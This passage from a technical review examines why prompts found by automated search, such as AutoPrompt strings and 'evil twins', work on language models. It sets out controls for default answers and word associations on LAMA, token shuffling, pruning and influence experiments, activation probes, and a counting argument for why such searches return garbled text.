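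This reasoning fails if the search can learn something from its training facts that helps with the test facts. Another result in the same paper suggests that it might. The facts in LAMA are distributed slightly differently from the training facts. When Shin and colleagues tested on facts from the same source as the training facts, AutoPrompt's lead over the mined prompts grew from 9 points to 14.

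### Guessing facts from other facts

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that training facts about some subjects help a good deal in predicting the test answers for others. They first tried two methods that involve no language model. Always giving the relation's most common training answer scored 17.3% on LAMA. A simple classifier that also learned which words in a subject's name go with which answers scored 24.6%. It learned, for instance, that organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA. The answers are also very unevenly distributed, and Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the test questions about continents.

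To test whether prompts could exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues ran the search on two versions of BERT without its pretrained knowledge, one with all the weights randomised and one with only the token vectors randomised. Any correct answer from the fully random version must come from the training facts.

AutoPrompt scored 0% on the fully random version. With random token vectors it averaged about 4% over the 41 relations, almost entirely by making the model repeat a common answer. OptiPrompt, the researchers' own method, which tunes a soft prompt, scored about 20% on the fully random version. The training facts therefore contain enough information to answer about a fifth of the test questions, but AutoPrompt could hardly use that information without a trained model.

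The score of 0% does not rule out that AutoPrompt exploits patterns in the training answers, because the search can exploit more in a trained model. For six relations, its prompts made the trained BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The string "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" made it answer "bishop" for every person whose position the test asked about. The search could not put the training answers themselves in the prompt, but it found "consecrated", a word associated with bishops.

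### How much of the lead survives

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if the simple classifier could predict it, or if BERT could after fine-tuning from random weights or random token vectors. About 31% of the facts were easy. AutoPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 points on the hard ones.

In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) used the blank-input control instead. They replaced each subject with a mask, recorded BERT's internal vector at the answer position, and subtracted it from the vector for the full question. They also limited the possible answers to the right type, such as cities for birthplaces. The table combines results from both studies, which used BERT-base and AutoPrompt's published prompts.

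| Test | Hand-written | Mined | AutoPrompt | Lead over hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, all facts | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 11.1 |
| Without names that hint at the answer | 21.8% | 28.7% | 31.3% | 9.5 |
| Easy facts | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 26.7 |
| Hard facts | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 2.4 |
| LAMA, answers of the right type only | 37.1% | 38.1% | 43.9% | 6.8 |
| The same with defaults subtracted | 32.4% | 31.0% | 33.4% | 1.0 |
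| Balanced answers of the right type | 20.0% | 19.7% | 20.6% | 0.6 |

The strictest controls leave 0.6 to 2.4 points of the original lead. Results vary more on other models. After Xu and colleagues subtracted the defaults, AutoPrompt led the hand-written prompts by 2.6 points on BERT-large but trailed them by 4.6 on RoBERTa-large.

On musical instruments, the score rose while recall got worse. AutoPrompt's prompt raised accuracy from 7.6% to 23.1%, but it made BERT answer "piano" almost every time. Accuracy rose from 7.8% to 87.7% on easy facts, where "piano" was often correct, and fell from 7.5% to 0.8% on hard facts. The average of 2.4 points is therefore the net result of real improvements on some relations and losses on others.

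Much of that average lead on hard facts comes from answer format. The hand-written prompt for citizenship, "[X] is ___ citizen", where [X] is the person's name, leads BERT to produce adjectives such as "Danish". The test accepts only country names, so the prompt scored zero. AutoPrompt's string, which ends with "internationally representing", scored 43.1% on the hard facts for this relation. Without this relation, the average lead would be 1.4 points. Retrieving these citizenships from BERT did not require garbled text, since the ordinary phrase "is a citizen of" scored 31.9% on the same facts.

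These controls may discard facts that BERT has learned. A statistical pattern can predict that Porsche makes the Porsche Cayenne, but BERT may also have learned it. Subtracting the default penalises the most common answer, which is a good guess when the model has little information about the subject. But defaults can also hide facts the model has learned. With the subject masked, BERT gave "Christian" a probability of 90% in the sentence about religion, and it gave the same answer for Albanians. Subtracting the default changed the answer for Albanians to "Muslim", the correct answer in the test. On the balanced test, the subtraction raised accuracy by about four points for both hand-written prompts and AutoPrompt.

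### Answers with and without the subject

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced that balanced test, in which every answer to a relation is correct equally often. With hand-written prompts, the large version of BERT scored 30.4% on LAMA but only 16.5% on the balanced test. BERT gave one of its five most common predictions on 52% of the balanced questions, whereas the five most common correct answers covered 8%.

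They also masked the subject and compared the model's answers with those it gave to complete questions. The two answer distributions had a correlation above 0.6 for more than half of the relations. When the question was where someone had worked, the prompt "was born in" scored 40.3%, while "used to work in" scored 11.0%. With the subject masked, "was born in" also produced answers whose distribution was much closer to the distribution of correct answers across the whole test.

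Cao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that earlier results measured how well a prompt fits the test's answers rather than what the model knows. Always giving the most common answer would score only 1.7% on the balanced test, so BERT must use the subject's name to reach 16.5%. Its score may also have fallen from 30.4% partly because the balanced test has rarer and therefore harder answers.

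In one experiment, researchers added ten solved examples to each question, which raised BERT's accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%. But when they ranked the correct answer only against other answers of the same type, its rank improved in 33% of cases and worsened in 31%. The examples mostly helped BERT give the right type of answer, such as a city, rather than the correct city.

Some gains from searched prompts survive a control. Shin and colleagues also gave BERT sentences that contained the answer, then replaced each answer with a random one, changing Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, for example. BERT had to use the sentence rather than facts learned in training. Accuracy fell to 56.4% with searched prompts and 28.0% with hand-written ones, and the searched prompts' lead grew from 22 points to 28. Shin and colleagues had repeated the search on the altered sentences, so it could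 find prompts that make BERT copy from the text, as the task requires.

### Instructions about grammar and fish stock

Blank inputs test whether a model uses the question. To test whether it uses the instruction, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) replaced proper instructions with misleading or irrelevant ones. The task was to decide whether one text follows from another. An irrelevant prompt might contain advice on boiling bonito flakes.

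The study used only handwritten prompts, and most of its experiments trained the model's weights on a few examples. Two kinds of experiment used frozen models. One tested T0, a family of models tuned to follow instructions but not trained on this task, and the other tested GPT-3 with 16 solved examples in the prompt.

T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, scored 78% with the question "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two texts, the same as with "Are we justified in saying". All the texts were grammatical, so it would have scored 52.7% if it had judged grammar as instructed. It scored 72% with a complaint about Middle English inflections.

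These are individual prompts, and on average T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind. GPT-3 did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant instructions, but worse with none. Its 16 examples probably made the task clear regardless of the wording. T0++ had no examples, but a pair of texts followed by a choice between "yes" and "no" may resemble tasks from its training closely enough for it to guess what to do.

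The label words mattered more than the instructions. Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT on 32 examples to judge whether one text follows from another. Median accuracy was 22 points higher when "yes" meant that it follows and "no" meant that it doesn't than when the labels were swapped. With a small version of T0, misleading instructions combined with "yes" and "no" often did much better than proper instructions combined with "cat" and "dog".

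A strange prompt can work even if most of its meaning doesn't affect the model's output. Before looking for a hidden message in a string found by search, researchers should compare its performance with that of an irrelevant sentence and of random tokens of the same length. The sentiment-rewriting prompts of Deng and colleagues did better than random tokens of the same length.

### The same controls on newer models

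Models newer than BERT and T0 show similar weaknesses in tests with ordinary prompts. Xu and colleagues found default answers in Llama 2, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters. With hand-written prompts, subtracting these defaults lowered its accuracy on LAMA from 51.9% to 48.4% and raised it on the balanced test from 27.5% to 31.9%.

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tests instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. One experiment removes the instructions, and others vary the examples or the option labels. Changing the style of the labels reduced accuracy significantly, although the questions and options meant the same as before. Label words, another superficial feature of the answer, also affected scores in Webson and Pavlick's experiments.

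*Identity or Evidence?* (2026) reverses the blank-subject control by keeping the names and removing the evidence. It tests a life-science benchmark in which AI agents predict whether a development programme advanced, normally using a dossier of evidence. Without the dossier, predictions were 84.9% accurate across 238 cases. When asked only to recall the recorded outcome, the model was right in 83.6% of the same cases, and the two sets of answers agreed 94% of the time. A good score on this benchmark may reflect memory of the outcome rather than skill in weighing evidence. A prompt search that optimises for the score on such a benchmark could raise it just by encouraging recall.

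*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of factual recall, counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one suitable context, such as the text it came from. It counts a fact as known only if the model can recall it across different phrasings and in both directions, for example from person to birthplace and vice versa. By this standard, success with a single searched prompt can't establish that a model knows a fact.

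Shin and colleagues may still have been right that models contain more facts than earlier tests suggested, although AutoPrompt's lead on LAMA is a poor measure of how many more. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) compared many phrasings of each fact and found that models contain more knowledge than even the best single template reveals.

### What a generator could exploit

Any generator that receives its reward through a frozen model can exploit the model's default answers, word associations and responses to format cues. The model has these tendencies whatever the benchmark, and the generator only needs to find text that triggers them, but the benchmark determines which ones raise the reward. Making the model always answer "piano" helps only if many of the correct answers are "piano", whereas correcting a bias towards one answer can raise accuracy even on balanced data.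 Format cues are often useful outside the test too. For example, a cue that makes the model answer with a country's name also helps a person who wants one.

Scorer flaws vary by benchmark. In LAMA, BERT's answer for the Dally M Medal was "prize" with the hand-written prompt and "award" with AutoPrompt's, and only "award" counted as correct. The search for flattery-related prompts described earlier exploited a different scorer flaw. A generator can learn to exploit such a flaw only if the scorer that rewards it has the same flaw.

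| Quirk | Evidence | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Default answers | When Xu and colleagues subtracted BERT's defaults, AutoPrompt's lead fell from 6.8 points to 1.0. | Use blank inputs, or data in which all answers are equally common. |
| Word associations | When Zhong and colleagues left out revealing names, AutoPrompt's lead over mined prompts fell from 8.1 points to 2.6. | Remove questions that a name gives away, or repeat the search on a model with random weights. |
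| Format cues | In the tests of Cao and colleagues, examples improved the type of answer but hardly the choice within that type. | Limit the answers to the right type, or rank the correct answer only against others of its type. |
| Scorer flaws | LAMA accepted "award" but not "prize", and the flattery test often gave the flattering answer the same letter. | Accept equivalent answers, shuffle the options, or use a second scorer. |

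## Which tokens matter, and what they do inside the model

The controls described so far test the prompt as a whole. To find out which tokens matter, researchers shuffle, replace or delete them and measure how the output changes. They also record the model's internal activity as it processes the prompt.

### Shuffling the tokens

In the evil-twins paper, Melamed and colleagues tested whether garbled prompts depend on token order as much as natural ones do. They randomly shuffled the tokens of 100 natural prompts and their garbled twins, several times each, and estimated the KL divergence between each prompt's outputs before and after shuffling. The table shows how often the natural prompt's outputs changed more than the twin's. A figure above 50% means that the twins depend less on order than the natural prompts do.

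| Model | Cold-started twins | Warm-started twins |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, seven sizes | 100% | – |
| Phi-2 | – | 97% |
| Gemma-2B, chat version | 63% | 84% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B, chat version | – | 25% |

Melamed and colleagues report no significant difference for Vicuna, but the 95% interval for its warm-started twins is 29% to 48%. That excludes an even split, so those twins were probably slightly more sensitive to order than the natural prompts.

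It is unclear why the models differ so much. Shuffling should affect a string less if it has no grammar to disrupt, which fits the results for Pythia and Phi-2 but not Mistral. Chat tuning does not explain the pattern, because the chat versions of Gemma and Mistral gave opposite results. The starting point of the search does not explain it either, since warm starts raised the figure for Gemma and lowered it for Vicuna. On Pythia, the twins were poor matches for the original prompts, and shuffling a string may not change much if the string only weakly constrains the output.

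In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023), Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues shuffled the ten tokens in each AutoPrompt prompt for RoBERTa-large. The model had to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the CommitmentBank dataset, shuffling lowered average accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%. On MNLI, it fell from 37.7% to 34.3%, a smaller drop, but the unshuffled prompts were already close to the accuracy of guessing among three classes, about 33%, so there was little room to fall.

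Ishibashi and colleagues' comparison does not support their conclusion that AutoPrompt strings depend on order more than manual prompts do. Reordering the manual prompt lowered accuracy on CommitmentBank only from 95.1% to 92.7%, but that prompt was just a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma, and the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights to use it. Accuracy was still 94.6% with all three marks deleted, so the tuned model could do the task almost as well without the prompt.

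The drop for the AutoPrompt strings themselves is better established. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) also reports large losses whenever AutoPrompt strings for factual recall were shuffled. Order therefore matters in these strings, even though they may look like loose collections of keywords.

### Replacing one token with a marker

The evil twins seem to contain a few meaningful words and a lot of debris. If the debris did nothing, replacing it should not change the output. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing one token at a time with a marker that stands for unknown text. If $r_i(p)$ is the prompt $p$ with the marker at position $i$, the effect of the replacement is

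$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r_i(p)).$$

Melamed and colleagues replaced the token at each of the first six positions, in both the twins and the natural prompts. The replacements generally had a larger effect on the twins. In Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, very few tokens in the twins could be replaced without any effect. They conclude that even the strange tokens are important.

The test has two weaknesses. It skips the end of any prompt longer than six tokens, and the end matters most. The marker is also an unusual input that may disturb the output by itself, so a large effect does not show that the original token was contributing anything useful.

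### Deleting tokens

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, deleted tokens instead. They had each model continue unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, always taking the most probable next token. They then used a variant of GCG to search for ten-token strings that made the model produce exactly the same continuation. They found 208 such strings for Pythia-6.9B, their main model, and pruned each one.

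1. Delete each token in turn and check whether the model still produces the same continuation.
2. Keep one of the shortened strings that pass, choosing at random if there are several.
3. Repeat with the shortened string until no further deletion passes or only one token remains.

One string was 'pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat? embry "', where the question mark stands for a hard-to-print character. It made the model write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." Pruning removed "proper", "SP 184" and the fragment after "critics", leaving 'pulls Ryan critics embry "'. The original Wikipedia text introduced a review by a critic at *Slant Magazine* and ended with an opening quotation mark. The pruned string therefore keeps a word for the subject, "critics", and the opening quotation mark.

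Pruning shortened 73.2% of the strings for Pythia-6.9B, removing an average of 2.6 tokens from those strings. Across all the strings, including those that could not be shortened, it removed an average of about 1.9 tokens out of ten. Results varied among the other five models.

| Model | Strings that could be shortened | Tokens removed, average over all strings |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 60% | 1.2 |
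| Pythia-6.9B | 73% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 86% | 2.9 |
| OLMo-1B | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 27% | 0.4 |

Some tokens are superfluous, possibly because the search had to fill ten positions even when fewer would have been enough. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and the like made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the remaining ones. In OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only chat-tuned model in the study, almost every token was necessary.

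These strings were probably among the easier ones to find. The continuations averaged only 8.4 tokens for Pythia-6.9B, and the researchers discarded every search that failed to reproduce its continuation exactly. According to Melamed and colleagues, Cherepanova and Zou found in *Talking nonsense* (2024) that garbled prompts are easier to find for shorter target texts and for familiar material such as Wikipedia.

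### The last token

Pruning almost never removed the last token of a garbled string. This token and the first token of the continuation typically form a pair about as common as pairs of neighbouring tokens in ordinary text. By contrast, most pairs of neighbouring tokens within the garbled strings never occur in the Pile, the collection of texts used to train Pythia.

A left-to-right model computes its next prediction at the position of the last token, and earlier tokens affect that prediction only through the information the model carries forward to that position. The search can put a strange word in the middle of the string with less harm to its objective than at the end, where the word would have to lead directly into the continuation.

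In RoBERTa, there is no sign that the last prompt token is special. In the template that Ishibashi and colleagues used, the blank came before the ten AutoPrompt tokens. Deleting the last token lowered accuracy on CommitmentBank by 5.4 points, while deleting others lowered it by between 2.7 and 8.9 points. These differences come from a small test set.

### Why deletion and replacement give different pictures

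Some tokens can be deleted without changing the output, even though nearly every replacement changes it, because a replacement also adds a new token that can itself change the output. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens at every position of the pruned strings. On average, about 303 of them, or 3%, left the continuation unchanged. At half of the positions, 15 or fewer did. A single arbitrary substitute, such as the marker for unknown text, would therefore nearly always change the continuation.

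The two studies also define a change differently. Suppose that a model gives the next word a 90% chance of being "stars" and a 10% chance of being "planets", and that deleting a token changes these to 60% and 40%. The most probable word is still "stars", so the deletion passes the pruning test. The KL divergence for this one word is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23,$$

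and similar changes over ten words would add up to about 2.3. A token can thus be unnecessary for one exact continuation and still affect the range of possible responses.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed and colleagues combined deletion with KL divergence. They gave each token an influence score,

$$s_i = d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{-i}),$$

where $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. They did this for evil twins on 17 open models of up to three billion parameters, and on their small children's-story model. One token per prompt typically had a far greater influence than the rest. The table shows the top three for two natural prompts and their twins.

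| Prompt | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom was nice and they played together in the grass. | full stop, 14.80 | "Tom", 7.65 | "played", 2.13 |
| Its twin, starting "Bee Squeak Dickie" | full stop, 16.23 | "Bee", 2.75 | "dancers", 0.74 |
| Construct a web address for a book recommendation website. | full stop, 4.00 | "Construct", 2.04 | "book", 1.74 |
| Its twin, starting "onas books auored" | closing punctuation, 3.68 | "URL", 2.65 | colon and asterisks, 0.77 |

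A prompt without its final full stop looks unfinished, so the model is likely to continue the sentence instead of starting a new one. This applies to the natural prompts as much as to the twins. Even a score of 0.74 means that a typical response becomes about half as probable. Many of the tokens that researchers call fillers may have small effects of this kind.

Natural prompts can also lose many tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned the original Wikipedia texts in the same way and could shorten more than 99.5% of them, removing 61% of the tokens on average. For example, the model still continued "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third" with "of which would come from the Treasury" after "the Government for" was removed. The texts averaged 39 tokens, about four times the length of the garbled strings, so they had more tokens that could be removed. But the marker test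 gave a similar result, with natural prompts again less sensitive. The search has only ten positions for information that ordinary language would repeat and spread out.

The choice of measure can hide a difference in how shuffling affects the two kinds of prompt. Rakotonirina and colleagues scored the overlap between continuations before and after shuffling with BLEU, which compares short runs of words and equals 1 for identical texts. Shuffling all the tokens reduced BLEU to 0.03 for the garbled strings and 0.02 for the pruned natural ones. Keeping the last token in place raised these scores only to 0.06 and 0.03. With so little overlap left, BLEU can't show which kind of prompt was affected more, but KL divergence could still separate the two on Pythia.

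### Keywords and fillers

Rakotonirina and colleagues divide the tokens left after pruning into keywords, which have few workable substitutes, and fillers, which have many. Substitutes for a keyword tend to be related in meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Fillers are often word fragments, digits or common surnames, and their substitutes may have nothing in common. Deleting a filler still changes the continuation, unlike deleting a superfluous token.

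Some keywords seem to contribute their ordinary meaning. One garbled string containing "Phoenix" produced a phrase about the largest city in Arizona. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto", the phrase changed to the largest city in Canada. To look for a general pattern, they took the replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total, and compared the words' meanings using a standard set of word vectors. The new prompt token was closer to the continuation's new word than to its old one in 59% of these cases, compared with 48% for the original prompt token. The tendency is weak and comes from the cases most likely to show it, but it suggests that the model builds the output partly from the meanings of separate tokens.

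People can also guess, to some extent, which tokens are important. The four researchers labelled tokens as important or not after seeing the string and its continuation. Tokens they called important had a median of two workable substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. All four agreed on 63.3% of a sample of 50 tokens, whereas four people guessing at random would agree on 12.5%. Because they knew the continuation, the result is weak evidence about whether a reader could predict what a garbled prompt will do.

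Readable words are easy to find in the evil twins too, such as "aerate soil" in the twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil". The twin of a request to create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform contains "data model for a driver on a car", with the end of "car" merged into other fragments. Its divergence of 1.6 is among the lowest in the paper. Warm-started searches begin from GPT-4's guess, which already included almost the same words, so this part could survive from the starting text. However, the cold-started twin of the question about atomic weapons also contained "nuclear", so starting words are not the only source of readable remnants.

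Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, measured how much such words can achieve alone. They shuffled the words of a sentence, inserted exclamation marks and ran a GCG-based search for strings from which two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, could reconstruct the original sentence. They then used the strings as background information for ordinary questions. One set was about invented entities, so the models could not answer from memory, and the other was simple arithmetic. The table shows average accuracy for the two models.

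| Background information | Invented entities | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 93% | 74% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 48% | 16% |
| Strings after the search | 90% | 31% |

For the first set, the model needs to find little more than the right word, because scoring was based on exact keywords. For arithmetic questions, it must also recover how the words and numbers relate. One string found by the search, about starfish, keeps the numbers 7, 5 and 14 but not the phrase that says there are 5 arms on each of 7 starfish. This probably explains why the strings recover much less of the original accuracy on arithmetic.

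The search clearly improved on the shuffled words. It may have restored useful parts of their order, found helpful extra tokens or removed distracting ones, but Duan and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these possibilities. When they removed the original words and barred the search from using them, performance fell considerably. Their strings therefore don't show that a model can understand a message written entirely in unrelated tokens.

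### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

A related dispute concerns DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. Its pictures sometimes contained garbled text. Melamed and colleagues recount that Daras and Dimakis (2022) copied this text into prompts, obtained recognisable images, and called the text a hidden vocabulary. The best-known example, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", produced pictures of birds.

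Raphaël Millière proposed a less mysterious explanation, based on how the system splits unfamiliar words into known pieces. "Apoploe" looks like a blend of the first few letters of Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers), the Latin names of two bird families. Its pieces could therefore activate associations with birds that the model learned from real names, even though the whole word exists in no language.

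Millière's *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) tested this idea by building new words. One method joins pieces of different languages' words for the same thing. The other imitates names in a subject area, such as scientific names, without copying whole pieces. Both could steer image generators, but the first was more reliable. Its success shows that word pieces are enough to produce the effect, but not that they caused every example Daras and Dimakis found.

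Both sides agree that the model responds to words that people don't recognise, but they disagree about whether these words form a private code with its own meanings or reuse pieces of human language. The multilingual fragments in the evil twins, such as "két" for "two", fit Millière's explanation. His explanation doesn't cover strings such as "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles", which consist of complete English words with no obvious connection to the original sentence.

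### Punctuation, nouns and rare words

Melamed and colleagues used a program to label the parts of speech in their garbled twins. Nouns were the largest group at almost every level of influence, but in models without chat tuning, the single most influential token was most often punctuation. Natural prompts followed much the same pattern. The program may be unreliable on the twins because it relies partly on sentence structure, which they lack.

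A clearer difference is that the twins use rarer tokens. In ordinary English, a few words such as "the" and "and" account for much of the text. Melamed and colleagues measured how evenly prompts use their tokens with normalised entropy,

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{w} P(w)\log P(w)}{\log N},$$

where $P(w)$ is the share of token $w$ and $N$ is the number of different tokens. It equals 1 if all the tokens are equally common. The natural prompts scored 0.71 on the children's-story model and 0.80 on Pythia-1.4B, while the twins scored 0.90 and 0.93. For these two models, the researchers had the training data and could confirm that the twins' tokens were also rarer there.

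They suggest that models have learned less about rare tokens, which may give the search stronger gradients. This is possible, but a simpler cause would produce the same pattern. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare in running text, so a search that ignores grammar and picks from the whole vocabulary will mostly pick rare ones. Comparing the twins with random strings would show whether the search favours rare tokens beyond this. The earlier search with a restricted vocabulary did no worse, which also suggests that strange tokens aren't specially needed.

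### Telling garbled prompts apart from the inside

The numbers in a token's vector change from layer to layer and are called activations. Melamed and colleagues tested whether these numbers reveal that a prompt is garbled. They took the vector at the last token of each prompt and calculated, for each number $j$ in the vector, the difference between its average for natural prompts and its average for twins:

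$$\Delta_j = \mathrm{mean}_{\text{natural}}(h_j) - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{twin}}(h_j).$$

The researchers kept only the few numbers with the largest differences and trained a simple classifier, called a sparse probe, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The probes were highly accurate even with very few numbers. As a control, they trained probes to separate one set of natural prompts from another, and these did little better than chance. They report that probes also did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from random ones, which is surprising, since random strings should be at least as easy to recognise as twins.

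Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, had obtained a similar result with two older models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. They compared natural prompts for factual recall with AutoPrompt strings and soft prompts. Their probes had to classify prompts for relations that were absent from the training data. For example, a probe trained on prompts about birthplaces and employers might have to recognise garbled prompts about continents, so it could not succeed by memorising the vocabulary of particular relations. Accuracy was still well above chance at every layer, although the probes used less than 1% of the available numbers.

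A probe like this could be useful as a filter that warns a model's operator about garbled input, but it does not explain why the input works. The activations might differ because of rare tokens or odd punctuation that have nothing to do with the answer. A probe could probably tell French prompts from English ones just as easily, and that would not show how the model answers them.

Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero at one layer, then checked how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. In most layers, this affected the twins and the natural prompts about equally, so these activations aren't a separate mechanism on which only the twins depend. Zeroing randomly chosen activations had less effect on both kinds of prompt, so the distinctive ones do matter to the output.

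### Different units, similar answers

Kervadec and colleagues also compared which units the prompts activate. These units sit in the feed-forward part of each layer, and some researchers regard them as places where a model stores facts. Kervadec and colleagues counted a unit as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects. For two prompts with sets of active units $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

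$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two prompts each activate 100 units and share 40, the overlap is 40 out of the 160 units that either activates, or 25%. Prompts of the same type overlapped by 33% to 66%, and prompts of different types by 13% to 26%.

Pairs of natural prompts with more overlap in the model's internal activity also gave the same answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.6. For pairs of a natural prompt and an AutoPrompt string, the correlation was 0.01 on the smaller model and 0.13 on the larger one. Two prompts can therefore produce similar answers with quite different activity inside the model.

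Kervadec and colleagues describe this as a distinct pathway for unnatural language. Their comparison does not include random strings, so we can't tell whether only effective prompts use the pathway or any garbled input does. OPT-1.3b answered 46.1% of the questions correctly with AutoPrompt strings and 28.8% with natural prompts, but some of the gain may come from default answers. The string they quote for continents, "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", includes the most common answer in the test. A prompt that makes the model repeat "Antarctica" could well activate different units from one that makes it look up a location.

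Kervadec and colleagues then looked for units that were typical of one type of prompt and strongly affected the output, and recorded which words in Wikipedia activated them most. For natural prompts, the lists contained mainly ordinary words. For AutoPrompt strings, the smaller model's lists included programming terms such as "handler" and "iterator", while the larger model's had more ordinary words but few function words or inflected verbs. Kervadec and colleagues suggest in their abstract that only natural prompts engage a genuinely linguistic circuit, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from four units typical of AutoPrompt strings in each model. They acknowledge that they cannot explain how such units help to produce the right answer.

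Their evidence about attention, which models use to draw on earlier tokens, is also mixed. They measured the smallest share of attention values that adds up to 90% of the total. On OPT-350m, this was 34.4% for natural prompts and 30.0% for AutoPrompt strings, which suggests that the model relied on fewer of the garbled tokens. On OPT-1.3b, the figures were 30.8% and 28.7%, but the intervals ran from about 17% to 85%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

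### From the first layer to the last

A twin and its natural prompt are different text but produce similar outputs, so they must become similar somewhere inside the model. Melamed and colleagues looked for this point by converting the last token's vector into next-token probabilities at every layer, using the step the model normally applies only after the final layer. They then calculated the KL divergence between the twin's probabilities and the natural prompt's.

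In chat-tuned models, the two predictions were similar in the early layers, moved apart in the middle and came together sharply in the last few. In models without chat tuning, the predictions tended to differ more from the start, but they also converged in the last few layers. Melamed and colleagues conclude that the later layers are crucial for making the twin work like the original.

The convergence is expected, because the search selected the twins for similar outputs and the researchers discarded any with a divergence above 10. Its timing is more informative, but the measurement may exaggerate how late the convergence happens. The conversion step is trained to interpret vectors from the last layer, so it could miss relevant information that two prompts already share in the middle layers in a form it can't decode.

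Duan and colleagues propose a more specific account: a model first filters out noise, then identifies how the remaining words are related. To study the filtering step, they deleted each token from their arithmetic strings and measured how much Llama-3-8B-Instruct's final-layer vector changed at the last position. Deleting tokens that also occur in the original sentence usually changed the vector more than deleting the added ones. This is consistent with the distinction between keywords and fillers that Rakotonirina and colleagues found using other models and a different search method.

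The evidence for reordering is weaker. Duan and colleagues show that the internal vectors for a searched string and its original become more alike as the model processes a question about them, especially at the words most relevant to the question. But in a left-to-right model, later words cannot change the vectors of earlier ones, so the growing similarity presumably comes from the vectors for the question, which is identical in both cases. Two unrelated passages might also become more alike if the same question followed them, but the paper does not include that comparison.

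They also converted intermediate vectors into words and found fragments in a more natural order. For example, they obtained "brandon", "he", "sold" and "86" near each other, among many repetitions, from a jumbled sentence about Brandon selling geckos. Such examples can suggest how a model might repair a sentence, but they don't establish that the answer depends on the repair. Researchers could test this by copying the vectors from the natural sentence into the model while it processes the garbled one, one layer at a time. If the copied vectors corrected wrong answers at early layers but made no difference at later ones, that would show by which layer the model has either recovered or lost the relationships between the words.

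## Theory: why the best prompt can look unlike the task

One reason searches so often return garbled strings is that there are far more of them than fluent ones. Measurements inside a model show how these strings act on it, but don't explain why searches find them so often.

### Counting the strings

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^5$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, strings of five tokens. Suppose about 80 tokens are plausible at each position in fluent text, in line with the perplexity of 82 that Deng and colleagues measured for their readable prompts. Then $80^5$, or about $3 \times 10^9$, of the strings are fluent, roughly one in 100 trillion. Each additional token makes the fluent share 625 times smaller.

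A fluent string is probably more likely to score well than a garbled one, since models learn mostly from fluent text. But even if it were a million times more likely, high-scoring garbled strings would still outnumber high-scoring fluent ones by about 100 million to one, so a search that ignores fluency would almost never land on a fluent string.

The argument also assumes that a search reaches each kind of string in proportion to how many there are. Real searches depend on where they start, and a generator built on a chat model starts by writing sentences. Counting also can't show what the single best string looks like. A strong enough search would find that string whether or not it was fluent, just as SODA recovered most of the hidden excerpts from children's stories.

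Counting therefore gives only a default expectation. An imperfect search with no preference for fluency will probably return garbled text, even if garbled text has no special effect on the model. Whether the best prompt is strange depends on what makes a prompt effective.

### A prompt as evidence

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, treat a prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is reading. A model's training text comes from many sources, which differ in hidden properties such as topic, style or sentiment. To predict the next token well, the model has to estimate these properties from the text so far. An ideal predictor would do this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. If $\tau$ is the hidden property, $s$ the prompt and $x$ the text to predict, it computes

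$$p(x \mid s) = \int p(x \mid \tau)\, p(\tau \mid s)\, d\tau.$$

In words, it averages the predictions for all possible values of $\tau$ and gives more weight to the values that fit the prompt.

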